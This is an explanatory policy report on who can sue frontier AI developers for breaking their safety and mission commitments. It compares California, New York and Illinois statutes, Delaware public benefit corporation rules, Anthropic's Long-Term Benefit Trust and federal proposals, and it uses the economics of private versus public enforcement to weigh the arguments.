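# Should outsiders be able to sue AI developers over safety and mission commitments?

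## What have AI developers promised, and who can enforce it today?

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models have made public promises about how they will do it. Safety commitments are statements, binding or not, about how a developer will limit the dangers of its models. A company might promise to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any that could. Mission commitments are purposes written into a developer's founding or governing documents, such as OpenAI's aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Three American states have passed laws that turn some safety commitments into legal duties. In most cases, though, only a public official, usually a state attorney general, can sue a developer for breaking a commitment.

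Suppose a California developer publishes a safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework promises an outside test of any model whose skill at cyberattacks passes a stated threshold. Under commercial pressure, the developer releases such a model without the test. Three outsiders object: a hospital network that built its records system on the developer's models, a charity that works on AI safety, and a rival developer that paid for the equivalent test on its own model and lost customers while it waited. No attack has followed, so they lack the usual ground for a lawsuit, an injury caused by the model. All three can complain to California's attorney general, but none can ask a court for the penalty that California law attaches to the breach.

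Standing is the legal right of a particular person or body to bring a particular claim to court. A legislature can let people outside the government sue by writing a private right of action into a statute. California did this for companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. Under SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, a person injured by a violation can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees. Many environmental statutes go further and allow citizen suits, in which a private person or group enforces a public law where the government has not.

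Standing and information are both parts of contestability, the degree to which people outside a company and its regulator can challenge what either of them decides. Even if a charity has the right to sue, it has little to challenge if it cannot see whether the developer ran its test. If it has that information but no legal claim, it can only publish what it knows.

The argument over who should be able to sue depends on two risks. If only one official can sue, the risk is regulatory capture, in which that official comes to serve the company they oversee or their own political ends. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he made a related charge against Washington, saying it had passed nothing similar "because many are captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. If private parties can sue, the risk is capture of the enforcement right, in which plaintiffs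 use a right granted for the public's sake to serve their private ends.

The rival in the example may sincerely want the test done. It may also want to delay a competing product or obtain the competitor's documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and testimony. A suit is strategic if the plaintiff brings it mainly to burden the defendant, whatever the verdict. The cost of such a suit depends partly on fee shifting, a rule that makes one side pay the other's legal costs.

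### How the form of a promise decides who can sue

A plaintiff's legal position depends on whether a safety commitment appears in a charity's charter, a framework required by statute, or a press release, even if the wording is the same.

| Form of commitment | Example | Who may sue | For what | Who may not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable purpose | The mission of the OpenAI Foundation | The state attorney general, the charity's own directors and, in some courts, a few private plaintiffs | Orders to directors, their removal, recovery of misused assets | The general public, users and rivals |
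| Public benefit corporation purpose | Anthropic; OpenAI Group | Holders of 2% of the shares or, after a listing, of the lesser of 2% and $2 million of stock | Mainly a declaration or an injunction | Anyone without the shares, however much the company's conduct affects them |
| Safety framework that a statute requires | Frameworks under California's SB 53 | The attorney general | Civil penalties | Users, charities and rivals; employees can sue only over retaliation |
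| Conditions agreed with an attorney general | Terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring | The official who made the agreement | Performance of the conditions | As a rule, anyone who is not a party |
| Voluntary pledge | The White House commitments of 2023 | Nobody on the pledge alone; consumer protection agencies if it misled the public | Orders against deception, and penalties under some laws | Most others, unless a consumer or contract claim fits |

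OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and charity law still governs the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls its commercial company. Courts bar most outsiders from suing over a charity's purpose. Some courts allow a suit by a private plaintiff who can show a special interest, meaning a closer connection to the charity than the general public has. In some states, the attorney general may also let a private party, called a relator, sue in the government's name.

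Agreements with attorneys general look more like contracts. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions on safety and control when they let OpenAI reorganise in October 2025, and they can enforce those conditions. A charity that wanted to enforce them would have to persuade a court that the parties meant to give it that right. Courts usually presume that the parties did not when a government contracts for the public's benefit, because otherwise nearly everyone would have a claim.

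Voluntary pledges are the hardest commitments for outsiders to enforce. In July 2023, seven developers promised the White House that they would test their models before release, among other things. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Neither document gives anyone a right to sue. A company that falsely tells customers it keeps such a pledge may be deceiving them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deception, but its founding statute does not let private parties sue. State consumer laws vary more, and lawyers are most likely to try a private suit under California's Unfair Competition Law.

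The user can also sue for breach of contract, for its own losses, if its contract with the developer repeats the promise of outside testing. A large hospital network might be able to bargain for such a clause, but a person paying a monthly subscription could not.

### The statutes of California, New York and Illinois

California was the first to give a framework legal force, through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable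 and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but said it was acting because not every company's reporting was consistent and sufficient. The act added a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance,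 fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The state can recover the penalty in "a civil action brought only by the Attorney General".

The developer in the opening example has therefore broken the law, and in California only the attorney general can act on it. For the smallest company that the act covers in full, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the largest, it is negligible unless a court counts many violations, and the act has no rule for counting them. The penalty clause also does not allow the attorney general to seek an order making the developer withdraw the model or carry out the missing test.

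The company also writes the promise and can change it. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If the developer in the example had deleted the testing promise the week before release, the attorney general would have had a much weaker case. Outsiders with a right to enforce frameworks would face the same limit, and that right could make things worse, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to promise less.

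Employees can also sue, but only on narrow grounds. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee", one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety or a violation of the act. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Reports to a charity or a newspaper are not protected. An employee who sues over retaliation need show only that the protected report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can issue an injunction that stays in force during an appeal, and it can award attorney's fees to a successful plaintiff. These provisions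 protect employees' jobs and freedom to speak, but they don't let employees force a company to run a safety test it has promised.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Both adopt the core duties in California's law. Their enforcement provisions differ from California's in penalty amounts, dates and one clause that is important to this report's question.

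| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow one's own framework | In force since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Who may sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
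| Private right of action | None granted; no express bar | Express bar | Express bar |
| Employees' own claims | Retaliation suit under the act, with injunction and fees | General state whistleblower law | General state whistleblower law |

In December 2026 a developer that ignores its framework thus faces a penalty under California's statute alone.

New York's maximum penalties were much higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until a 2026 amendment cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes as S. 8828, also provides that nothing in the act creates "a private right of action associated with violations of this article". Illinois lawmakers amended their bill to add the equivalent sentence, according to the Daily Herald. The attorney general is not the only enforcer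 in either state, since an agency can impose smaller fines of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. No private party receives a share of this money. Illinois pays the penalties into a fund of the attorney general's office, which gives that office a modest incentive to bring cases.

California's act has no such bar. It reserves the civil penalty to the attorney general but, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its comparison of the three laws, has no sentence disclaiming private suits. A plaintiff could argue from that gap that private suits are allowed, because the word "only" is attached to the penalty, the act preserves rights and remedies under other laws, and an injunction is not a penalty. The opposing argument is that California's lawmakers let private people sue over companion chatbots in the same session, so their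 silence in SB 53 was a choice. The second argument seems stronger on whether SB 53 itself creates a private claim, but weaker against a plaintiff who sues under another law and cites the breach of SB 53 as evidence. The New York and Illinois acts also preserve existing remedies, so a person injured by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim in all three states.

These statutes do give outsiders information and a way to report incidents. A developer must publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to a state office. In each state, the office must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public, so the charity in the example could file a report and never hear back. It also could not read the developer's own incident reports, because all three states exempt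 them from public records law. Developers can black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The states will publish anonymised summaries of incidents, California from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by January 2029.

Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, a provision that California's legislature removed from SB 53 before passage (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must examine unredacted materials and describe any material departure from the requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. TechNet, an industry group, told Illinois legislators that the bill would make private actors judge safety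 in highly subjective ways without national standards to guide them. This objection has some force against auditors, but more against private plaintiffs, who would have less access and more to gain when they brought the same unsettled questions to a judge. Yet an audit that found a departure would remove the worst of the guesswork, because a charity could learn from the report what the developer had failed to do. The charity would still depend on the attorney general to act on it.

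Defenders of this model see disclosure itself as the main benefit. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason to let companies write their own frameworks, but it does not settle who should act when a company fails to follow one.

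### Suing a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI Group (OpenAI's commercial company) are Delaware public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies, but section 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

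Under Section 365, a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or an interest affected by the company's conduct. Members of the public therefore could not sue OpenAI's directors for giving no weight to humanity's benefit. Even when a plaintiff is entitled to sue, the test favors directors. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it was informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that discussed the missing cyberattack test, wrote down its reasons and released the model anyway would probably pass. Money damages are even harder to win, because failure to balance does not count as bad faith unless the company's certificate says it does.

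Under Section 367, plaintiffs can bring the case only if they own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the plaintiffs need only the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock.

Going public would greatly reduce the stake that shareholders of a large AI developer need in order to sue. In October 2025, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, which made a 2% stake worth $10 billion. Only the founding nonprofit and a few giant investors could hold that much, and shares in a private company are hard to buy anyway. Once a company's shares trade on an exchange, the threshold is 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so $2 million is enough at any company worth more than $100 million. At a $500 billion company, that is 0.0004% of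 the stock, 5,000 times less than the 2% required before listing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private at the end of 2025, when the press was reporting that each was preparing for a share offering.

The lower threshold would let the charity sue, either by joining a thousand supporters who each own $2,000 of stock or by having a foundation invest part of its endowment. It would also let the rival sue, since $2 million is less than the lawsuit itself would cost. Delaware law keeps some safeguards. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, must have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision, so the rival would have to buy stock before the developer skipped the test. Courts can also turn away a derivative plaintiff whose outside interests conflict with those of the other stockholders, and competition is an obvious conflict. But the statute itself doesn't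 restrict suits by motive, and a patient competitor could hold a small stake for years at no real cost.

Competitors already own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Court filings that became public in March 2025 put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14%, and Microsoft, which builds its own models, held about 27% of OpenAI's commercial company after the 2025 restructuring. Both stakes were far above the 2% that section 367 requires. Their investment contracts may restrict what they can do with the shares, and each had billions of dollars at stake in the company it might sue. Even so, the 2% rule can allow a wealthy competitor to sue a private company while excluding every charity.

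### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added a second safeguard for its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock with no ordinary financial value. The stock lets the trustees elect a growing share of Anthropic's board, eventually a majority. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, so that they can favour the mission over returns.

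The trust is a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim and has no beneficiaries. Beneficiaries normally go to court when trustees neglect their duties, so a purpose trust has to name someone else who can. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman reported in October 2023 that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient percentage of the equity for a sufficient time. They gave neither the percentage nor the period. The holding period would stop people from buying stock shortly before suing, which section 367 allows, so the trust is better designed in that respect. Users and charities have no right to enforce the agreement.

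The people who can enforce Anthropic's trust can also weaken it. According to the company's 2023 account, sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If the trustees did nothing while the company abandoned its framework, only the company itself and its investors could sue, and some of those investors might have wanted the framework abandoned.

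### What Congress may change

Some federal bills would make it easier for private parties to sue AI developers. Others would preempt (override) state law, which could take away the enforcement that exists now.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed in July. It would require developers under federal law to comply with their own frameworks and undergo a yearly compliance audit. Independent verification organisations would also assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Department would license these organisations only after finding them independent of the AI industry. State attorneys general could opt in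 to receive reports and referrals. A licensed verifier would be an outsider with real access, which the charity in the example lacks, but that access would depend on a licence that a federal official could revoke.

Senate negotiators were working on a different plan in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Whether outsiders could sue would depend on text that the negotiators had not yet published. Since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, federal courts have refused to find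 a private right of action in a statute unless Congress intended one, so a duty of care with no clause on private suits would probably leave enforcement to the government. If the law also displaced SB 53, California's attorney general could no longer seek that law's penalty, and fewer people than today could challenge a developer for violating its own safety framework.

The push in the other direction concerns people whom AI has already hurt. On September 30, several senators of both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, Trahan proposed a draft bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems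 Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* specifies that people harmed by AI systems could sue for damages. On that description, the bill would help victims of a cyberattack carried out by an untested model but do little for a charity that wanted the model tested before any attack. Such liability may still make developers keep their promises, since a skipped test would look bad to a jury, but it allows suits only after someone has been harmed.

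On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles, including mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). The November elections improved the prospects of such plans because Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that they are preparing bills on company liability as well as on testing.

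That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined his own proposal for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government, rather than the outside testers and evaluators, would have the power to block a training run it considered too risky.

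## Why might letting outsiders sue help, and why might it hurt?

Developers may find it easy to ignore outsiders who can observe but not act, like the evaluators in Amodei's proposal. The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made that argument about regulation. In a 1991 article, *Tripartism*, and a 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, they proposed giving public interest groups the same powers as the regulator, including the power to sue.

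### Tripartism and contestable guardianship

A regulator gets the best results from a company it knows well, but that familiarity also makes the regulator easier to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the benefits of cooperation with a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. If a factory makes an honest effort and the agency overlooks technical violations, the factory removes 100 tons of sulphur at a cost of $2 million. If the factory cheats an agency that trusts it, it removes 50 tons and spends $1 million. If the agency accepts the factory's effort but then also insists on the legally required equipment, the factory removes 125 tons and pays $4 million. Either side can therefore gain in the short run by not cooperating, but if neither cooperates, the factory removes 75 tons and pays $3 million, which is worse for both than if they had cooperated.

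Repeated dealings can solve this problem. The agency cooperates until the factory cheats, then enforces strictly until it complies again. The factory then gains nothing by cheating, as long as both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. But repeated dealings also give the factory time to win officials over or find out which of them take bribes. Agencies often guard against this by rotating inspectors, which also destroys the cooperation. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, co-written by Braithwaite, found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired from the industry. A state office for frontier AI oversees a handful of companies in one industry, and many of the people who understand the models best have worked for those companies.

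Tripartism would let a public interest group and its members see all the information the regulator has, join the regulator's negotiations with the company, and sue as the regulator can. If SB 53 worked this way, the charity in the opening example could read the developer's incident reports and question the developer about the missing cyberattack test. If the attorney general did not pursue the case, the charity could itself sue for the penalty.

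Because any one group could sue, the company would be safe only if it captured the agency and every group with that right. Suppose capturing each one costs $3 million and skipping the test is worth $10 million. If the company has to capture only the agency, it still gains $7 million. If four groups can also sue, it has to spend $15 million, which is more than it gains by cheating. Some campaigners would also refuse any bribe. "What company would be foolish enough to consider offering Ralph Nader a bribe?" Ayres and Braithwaite ask, referring to the American consumer advocate.

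Someone still has to watch the groups, and appointing a guardian for each guardian would never end. Ayres and Braithwaite propose contestable guardianship, an idea they adapt from economics. A company with few competitors may keep its prices low to avoid attracting a new one. Similarly, a group that sells out should fear that another group, or a challenger within its own ranks, will expose the deal and take its place. This requires that members of many groups can find out what the regulator has agreed to, and that new groups can raise money. The threat would therefore be weaker among charities that all depend on the same few donors.

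The two authors do not expect these groups to be selfless. They would accept a trade union as guardian of workplace safety, car rental firms as guardians of car quality, and flour millers as challengers of an arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. By that reasoning, the rival developer in the opening example might be the best-informed guardian available.

Ayres and Braithwaite worried more that outside groups would be too eager to punish companies. A group's leaders may gain more from losing a fight their supporters admire than from settling quietly, because donations can fall when a group becomes conciliatory, and some leaders plan to enter politics. Scholz found that across 34 American states, enforcement of workplace safety rules was less effective where workers complained to the regulator more often, though poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite think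 groups are overzealous largely because they are shut out of the regulatory process. In their model, a group that cannot tell whether a company is cheating does best to demand punishment every time. If the group has the regulator's information and takes part in the negotiations, it can hold out for real improvements, as they say the large Australian and Swedish union federations do.

Unions are a favourable case, however, because their members can lose their jobs if they ruin an employer. The members of an AI safety charity lose little if a developer delays a model for no good reason. Letting any group sue also makes it more likely that a zealous one can. If each of ten groups independently has a one in ten chance of being zealous, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. The simplest form of tripartism avoids this by giving the powers to a single group chosen by the state or a council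 of groups, but a captured state could choose a compliant one. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critical review, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected empowered groups to sue only as a last resort, since negotiating is cheaper and gives them more say. But they thought companies and officials would take a group seriously in negotiations only if it could sue. The threat of a lawsuit is empty if a group with a good case could never afford to bring one.

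### What private plaintiffs want from a lawsuit

The economic case against private enforcement rests on what the plaintiff stands to gain. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that private firms should catch offenders and keep the fines. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that such firms would enforce the law too much.

Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm. If the state caught every violator, a fine of $1 million would be enough. It is cheaper to catch one violator in ten and fine that one $10 million, because the expected penalty is the same and the state needs fewer investigators. But a private enforcer who could collect the $10 million will spend more to pursue it, so the higher fine increases enforcement when the state meant to reduce it.

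Landes and Posner acknowledged that they had compared private enforcers with an ideal public enforcer, and that comparing them with real agencies would require a theory of how agencies behave. Their result also depends on how much money the enforcer can win. The penalty under SB 53 is tiny compared with the harm it is meant to prevent, and a charity that received no share of the money would have no financial reason to overspend on pursuing it. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to pay outsiders bounties for suing, but a weak reason to deny them standing.

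Landes and Posner also noticed that an enforcer may let an offence go ahead because catching a completed one pays better than catching an attempt. A rival that learned of the missing test a month before launch might likewise keep quiet until the launch, when a court order would do its competitor the most damage. But they saw no good reason to think that private enforcers would pursue the innocent more often than public ones do, since false accusations are usually expensive to prove. That reasoning doesn't cover a plaintiff who can benefit from suing without winning.

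Private suits can lead to too little enforcement as well as too much. Shavell (1982), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, pointed out that plaintiffs ignore the defendant's legal costs when deciding whether to sue, which tends to produce too many suits. They also ignore the good that a suit does by making other people more careful, which can produce too few. There is no reason for the two errors to cancel out. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, extended the argument to decisions about settling and about how much to spend on a trial. For example, a plaintiff that sued over the missing test might accept a payment and drop the case, leaving the test undone.

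Shavell's plaintiff ignores the defendant's costs, but a competitor may want them to be as high as possible. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why increasing a rival's costs can be a better strategy than predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out. The strategy is profitable even if the rivals stay in business, because they produce less and the company can charge more. It does not require the company to lose money first in the hope of recovering it later, or to have more money than its rivals. Salop and Scheffman's examples include boycotts and mandatory product standards, which may cost a dominant company almost nothing while shutting out its competitors.

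Salop and Scheffman did not discuss lawsuits, and their model fits lawsuits imperfectly. It mainly concerns the cost of producing each additional unit, whereas a legal bill is a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how much the defendant sells. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak showed that a well-placed company can profit from raising competitors' fixed costs, including through vexatious litigation, even if its own fixed costs rise by as much or more. It gains because fewer companies remain in the market, so the tactic works best against competitors that are already struggling.

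A lawsuit often costs the defendant far more than the plaintiff. A Cato Institute article on predatory pricing reports that defending one case commonly costs tens of millions of dollars. The plaintiff may be able to hire lawyers who are paid only if they win, while the defendant pays by the hour and often has to hand over more documents. In *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws*, Snyder and Kauper write that competitors may sue to burden a rival with litigation costs, block its mergers or restrain its price cuts. Theory can't establish how often they do so.

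### When private suits do more good than harm

A rival may be a dangerous plaintiff, but it usually knows more than the government about what its competitor has done. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2008) built a model in *Private v. public antitrust enforcement* to weigh that advantage against the danger.

In the model, a company has an opportunity to shift profits of T from its rival to itself. The opportunity may be lawful and good for consumers, like a better product, or unlawful and bad for them. If the company takes it, the rival learns which kind it was, while the agency gets a signal that is right more often than not. The agency can sue, and if it does not, the rival can. The court rules correctly with probability r, which is more than one half. A company that loses must undo what it did and pay the rival T.

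The rival loses T whether its competitor cheated or simply made a better product, so it has a reason to sue in either case. If courts rule correctly with probability r, a suit brings the rival rT on average when the act was unlawful and (1 − r)T when it was lawful. If the rival's legal costs fall between those two amounts, it sues only over unlawful acts.

Suppose a rival that sues a developer receives $50 million if it wins, and the suit costs the rival $10 million and the developer $20 million. If the court is right 90% of the time, a true claim is worth $45 million to the rival on average and a false one $5 million, so the rival sues only if the developer has broken the law. The developer knows this and obeys the law, so nobody goes to court. If the court is right only 70% of the time, a false claim is worth $15 million, which is more than the suit costs the rival, so the rival sues over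 good products too. If defending the suit then cost the developer $40 million instead of $20 million, the developer would do better not to launch a good product at all.

McAfee and colleagues conclude that adding private antitrust suits to public enforcement always raises welfare if courts are accurate enough. If courts are less accurate, private suits help only if government litigation is expensive enough. Private enforcement alone is never strictly the best system, so the government should keep its power to sue. In the model, the government seldom uses that power if rivals can sue cheaply, because it can leave the suits to them. They note that private antitrust suits in the United States outnumbered public ones by nine to one between 1970 and 1995.

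A legislature could also change how much the rival receives. Suppose a court that is right 70% of the time still makes the losing company pay $50 million, but the rival gets only half and the public gets the rest. A true claim is then worth $17.5 million to the rival on average, and a false one $7.5 million. Since a suit costs $10 million, only the true claim is worth bringing. Alternatively, the law could ban private suits and let the rival pay the agency a fee to sue. If the fee were $25 million, the rival would pay it for a true claim, worth $35 million, but not for a false one, worth $15 million. The agency could then infer from the payment that the claim was true, which it could not find out for itself. This works only if the agency cannot sue without the fee, since otherwise the rival might wait for it to sue at public expense.

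For AI, the model implies that the effect of letting outsiders sue depends heavily on how specific the developer's promise is. A court can probably determine accurately whether a developer commissioned an outside test. It is much more likely to misjudge whether the test was thorough enough, and that uncertainty gives a false claim its value.

The model also assumes that the agency wants to stop all harmful acts and no others. McAfee and colleagues admit that real officials also consider their careers and political pressures, and that the more these influence them, the stronger the case for private suits. The model therefore leaves out regulatory capture, the danger that tripartism is meant to address. It also leaves out charities and any other plaintiffs that are not competitors. McAfee and colleagues note that competitors have little reason to sue over price-fixing, because they may benefit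 from the higher prices. Rival AI developers might not sue for a similar reason if all of them were skipping the same safety test.

Antitrust scholars still disagree about private suits. Lancieri (2026), in *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, reviewed all 474 antitrust decisions the Supreme Court made over 130 years and argues that private litigation is irreplaceable. He attributes its decline partly to an ideologically mixed coalition of justices who opposed enforcement.

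### A hypothetical example: the rival and the charity

All the figures in this example are hypothetical. A plaintiff sues if

p·g + d > c

where p is the chance of winning, g the private gain from winning, d the gain from burdening the defendant, and c the cost of the suit. The plaintiff gets d whatever the verdict, so p does not affect it.

A rival is considering suing a developer for skipping a safety test that the developer probably ran. The rival has a 10% chance of winning $20 million, and the suit would cost it $10 million. It wouldn't sue for the expected winnings alone, which are only $2 million. But the suit would also delay the developer's next model and tie up its engineers, which is worth $50 million to the rival. The rival sues because its total expected gain is $52 million, well above the $10 million cost.

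A charity has good evidence that another developer did skip its test. A suit would cost the charity $5 million and have a 0.6 chance of winning, and a win would avert $1 billion of harm. The charity would receive no money if it won and has nothing to gain from burdening the developer, so g and d are both zero. It does not sue, although the suit's expected benefit to society is $600 million.

Suppose a new rule reduces d for the rival from $50 million to $5 million. The rival's total gain falls to $7 million, which is less than the cost of the suit, so it does not sue. The charity's decision does not change, because its d was already zero.

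Fee shifting can help or hurt the charity, depending on its form. In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers. Under one-way fee shifting, a plaintiff recovers its costs if it wins and does not have to pay the defendant's if it loses. The charity would then bear its $5 million in costs only if it lost. The chance of that is 0.4, so its expected cost would fall to $2 million, which closes three-fifths of the gap. Under a loser-pays rule, the charity would also have to pay the developer's costs if it lost. If those came to $10 million, its expected cost would be 0.4 × $15 million, or $6 million, which is more than the $5 million it would pay without fee shifting.

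The table compares these rules. It assumes that the developer also spends $10 million defending itself against the rival.

| Rule | Rival's gain and expected cost | Charity's gain and expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs, d = $50m for the rival | $52m and $10m: sues | $0 and $5m: stays away |
| Each side pays its own costs, d = $5m for the rival | $7m and $10m: stays away | $0 and $5m: stays away |
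| One-way fee shifting, d = $5m for the rival | $7m and $9m: stays away | $0 and $2m: stays away |
| Loser pays, d = $5m for the rival | $7m and $18m: stays away | $0 and $6m: stays away |

Repaying the charity's actual costs when it wins doesn't fully solve the problem, because the charity could always lose and the repayment includes nothing extra to make up for that risk. For a case that cost $5 million, a court would have to award more than $8.3 million, unless someone valued the win for its own sake. If each side pays its own costs, the charity's donors would have to value a win at more than $8.3 million to justify the suit. With one-way fee shifting, $3.3 million is enough.

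The rival brings a bad suit and the charity doesn't bring a good one for the same reason. In deciding whether to sue, neither factors in the $1 billion of harm or counts the developer's legal costs as a loss. Making lawsuits more expensive for everyone would be a poor remedy, because the cost would have to exceed $52 million to deter the rival, and $5 million is already too much for the charity. Useful rules would reduce d for the rival and either raise g or lower c for the charity.

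### Mixed motives

In the example, the rival has a weak claim and the charity a strong one, but a litigant with a bad motive can have a sound claim. Suppose the rival has the charity's evidence and the same 0.6 chance of winning. Even if it cares only about hurting its competitor, its suit would avert the same $1 billion of harm. A ban on suits by competitors would block that suit, but reducing d to $5 million would not, because the rival would still gain $17 million from a suit that cost $10 million. With d at $5 million, the rival would sue only if its chance of winning was better than one in four, whereas with d at $50 million it would sue even with no chance of winning. Reducing the reward for burdening a defendant therefore makes a rival choose its cases on their merits, without requiring a judge to determine its motive.

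Some ways of reducing d would also hurt the charity. Discovery is one of the heaviest burdens on a defendant, but the charity may rely on it to prove its case. If limits on discovery halved the charity's chance of winning to 0.3, the suit's expected benefit to society would fall from $600 million to $300 million, and the charity's expected cost under one-way fee shifting would rise from $2 million to $3.5 million. Tripartism reduces this conflict by giving groups the regulator's information before they sue.

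Charities have private motives too. Suppose the publicity from suing a famous AI company would bring the charity $7 million in donations, whatever the verdict. In the formula, that money counts as d. If each side pays its own costs, the charity would now bring a hopeless case as readily as its strong one. Under a loser-pays rule, the strong case would have an expected cost of $6 million and still be worth bringing, but a hopeless one would cost $15 million and would not. The loser-pays rule is therefore the best check on a charity that sues for publicity, although it also discourages a selfless charity the most.

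Even a plaintiff that is not a competitor can profit from the defendant's burden by offering to drop the case. A developer facing $50 million of disruption might pay $10 million to end it, and a charity could accept the money as a grant. A competitor could also sue through a charity, paying the charity's $5 million in legal costs to get the $50 million benefit of disrupting the developer. A rule against suits by competitors would not stop this if the competitor kept its funding secret.

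## How well do public officials enforce when only they may sue?

An attorney general gains no customers when a developer delays a model, and cannot accept a grant in exchange for dropping the case. If only that official may sue, a rival has no right to sue that it could misuse, and no reason to secretly fund a charity's lawsuit.

A single enforcer can also set priorities. A safety framework may contain dozens of promises, and a large developer will break some of them in ways that endanger nobody, such as by publishing a report two days late. An attorney general can ignore that breach and spend the office's time on a cyberattack test the developer skipped. If ten charities could sue, each might pursue the breach that mattered most to its own donors. They might also ask ten different judges to interpret the same vague sentence. Voters can replace an attorney general whose choices they dislike,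 but they can't replace a charity's leaders.

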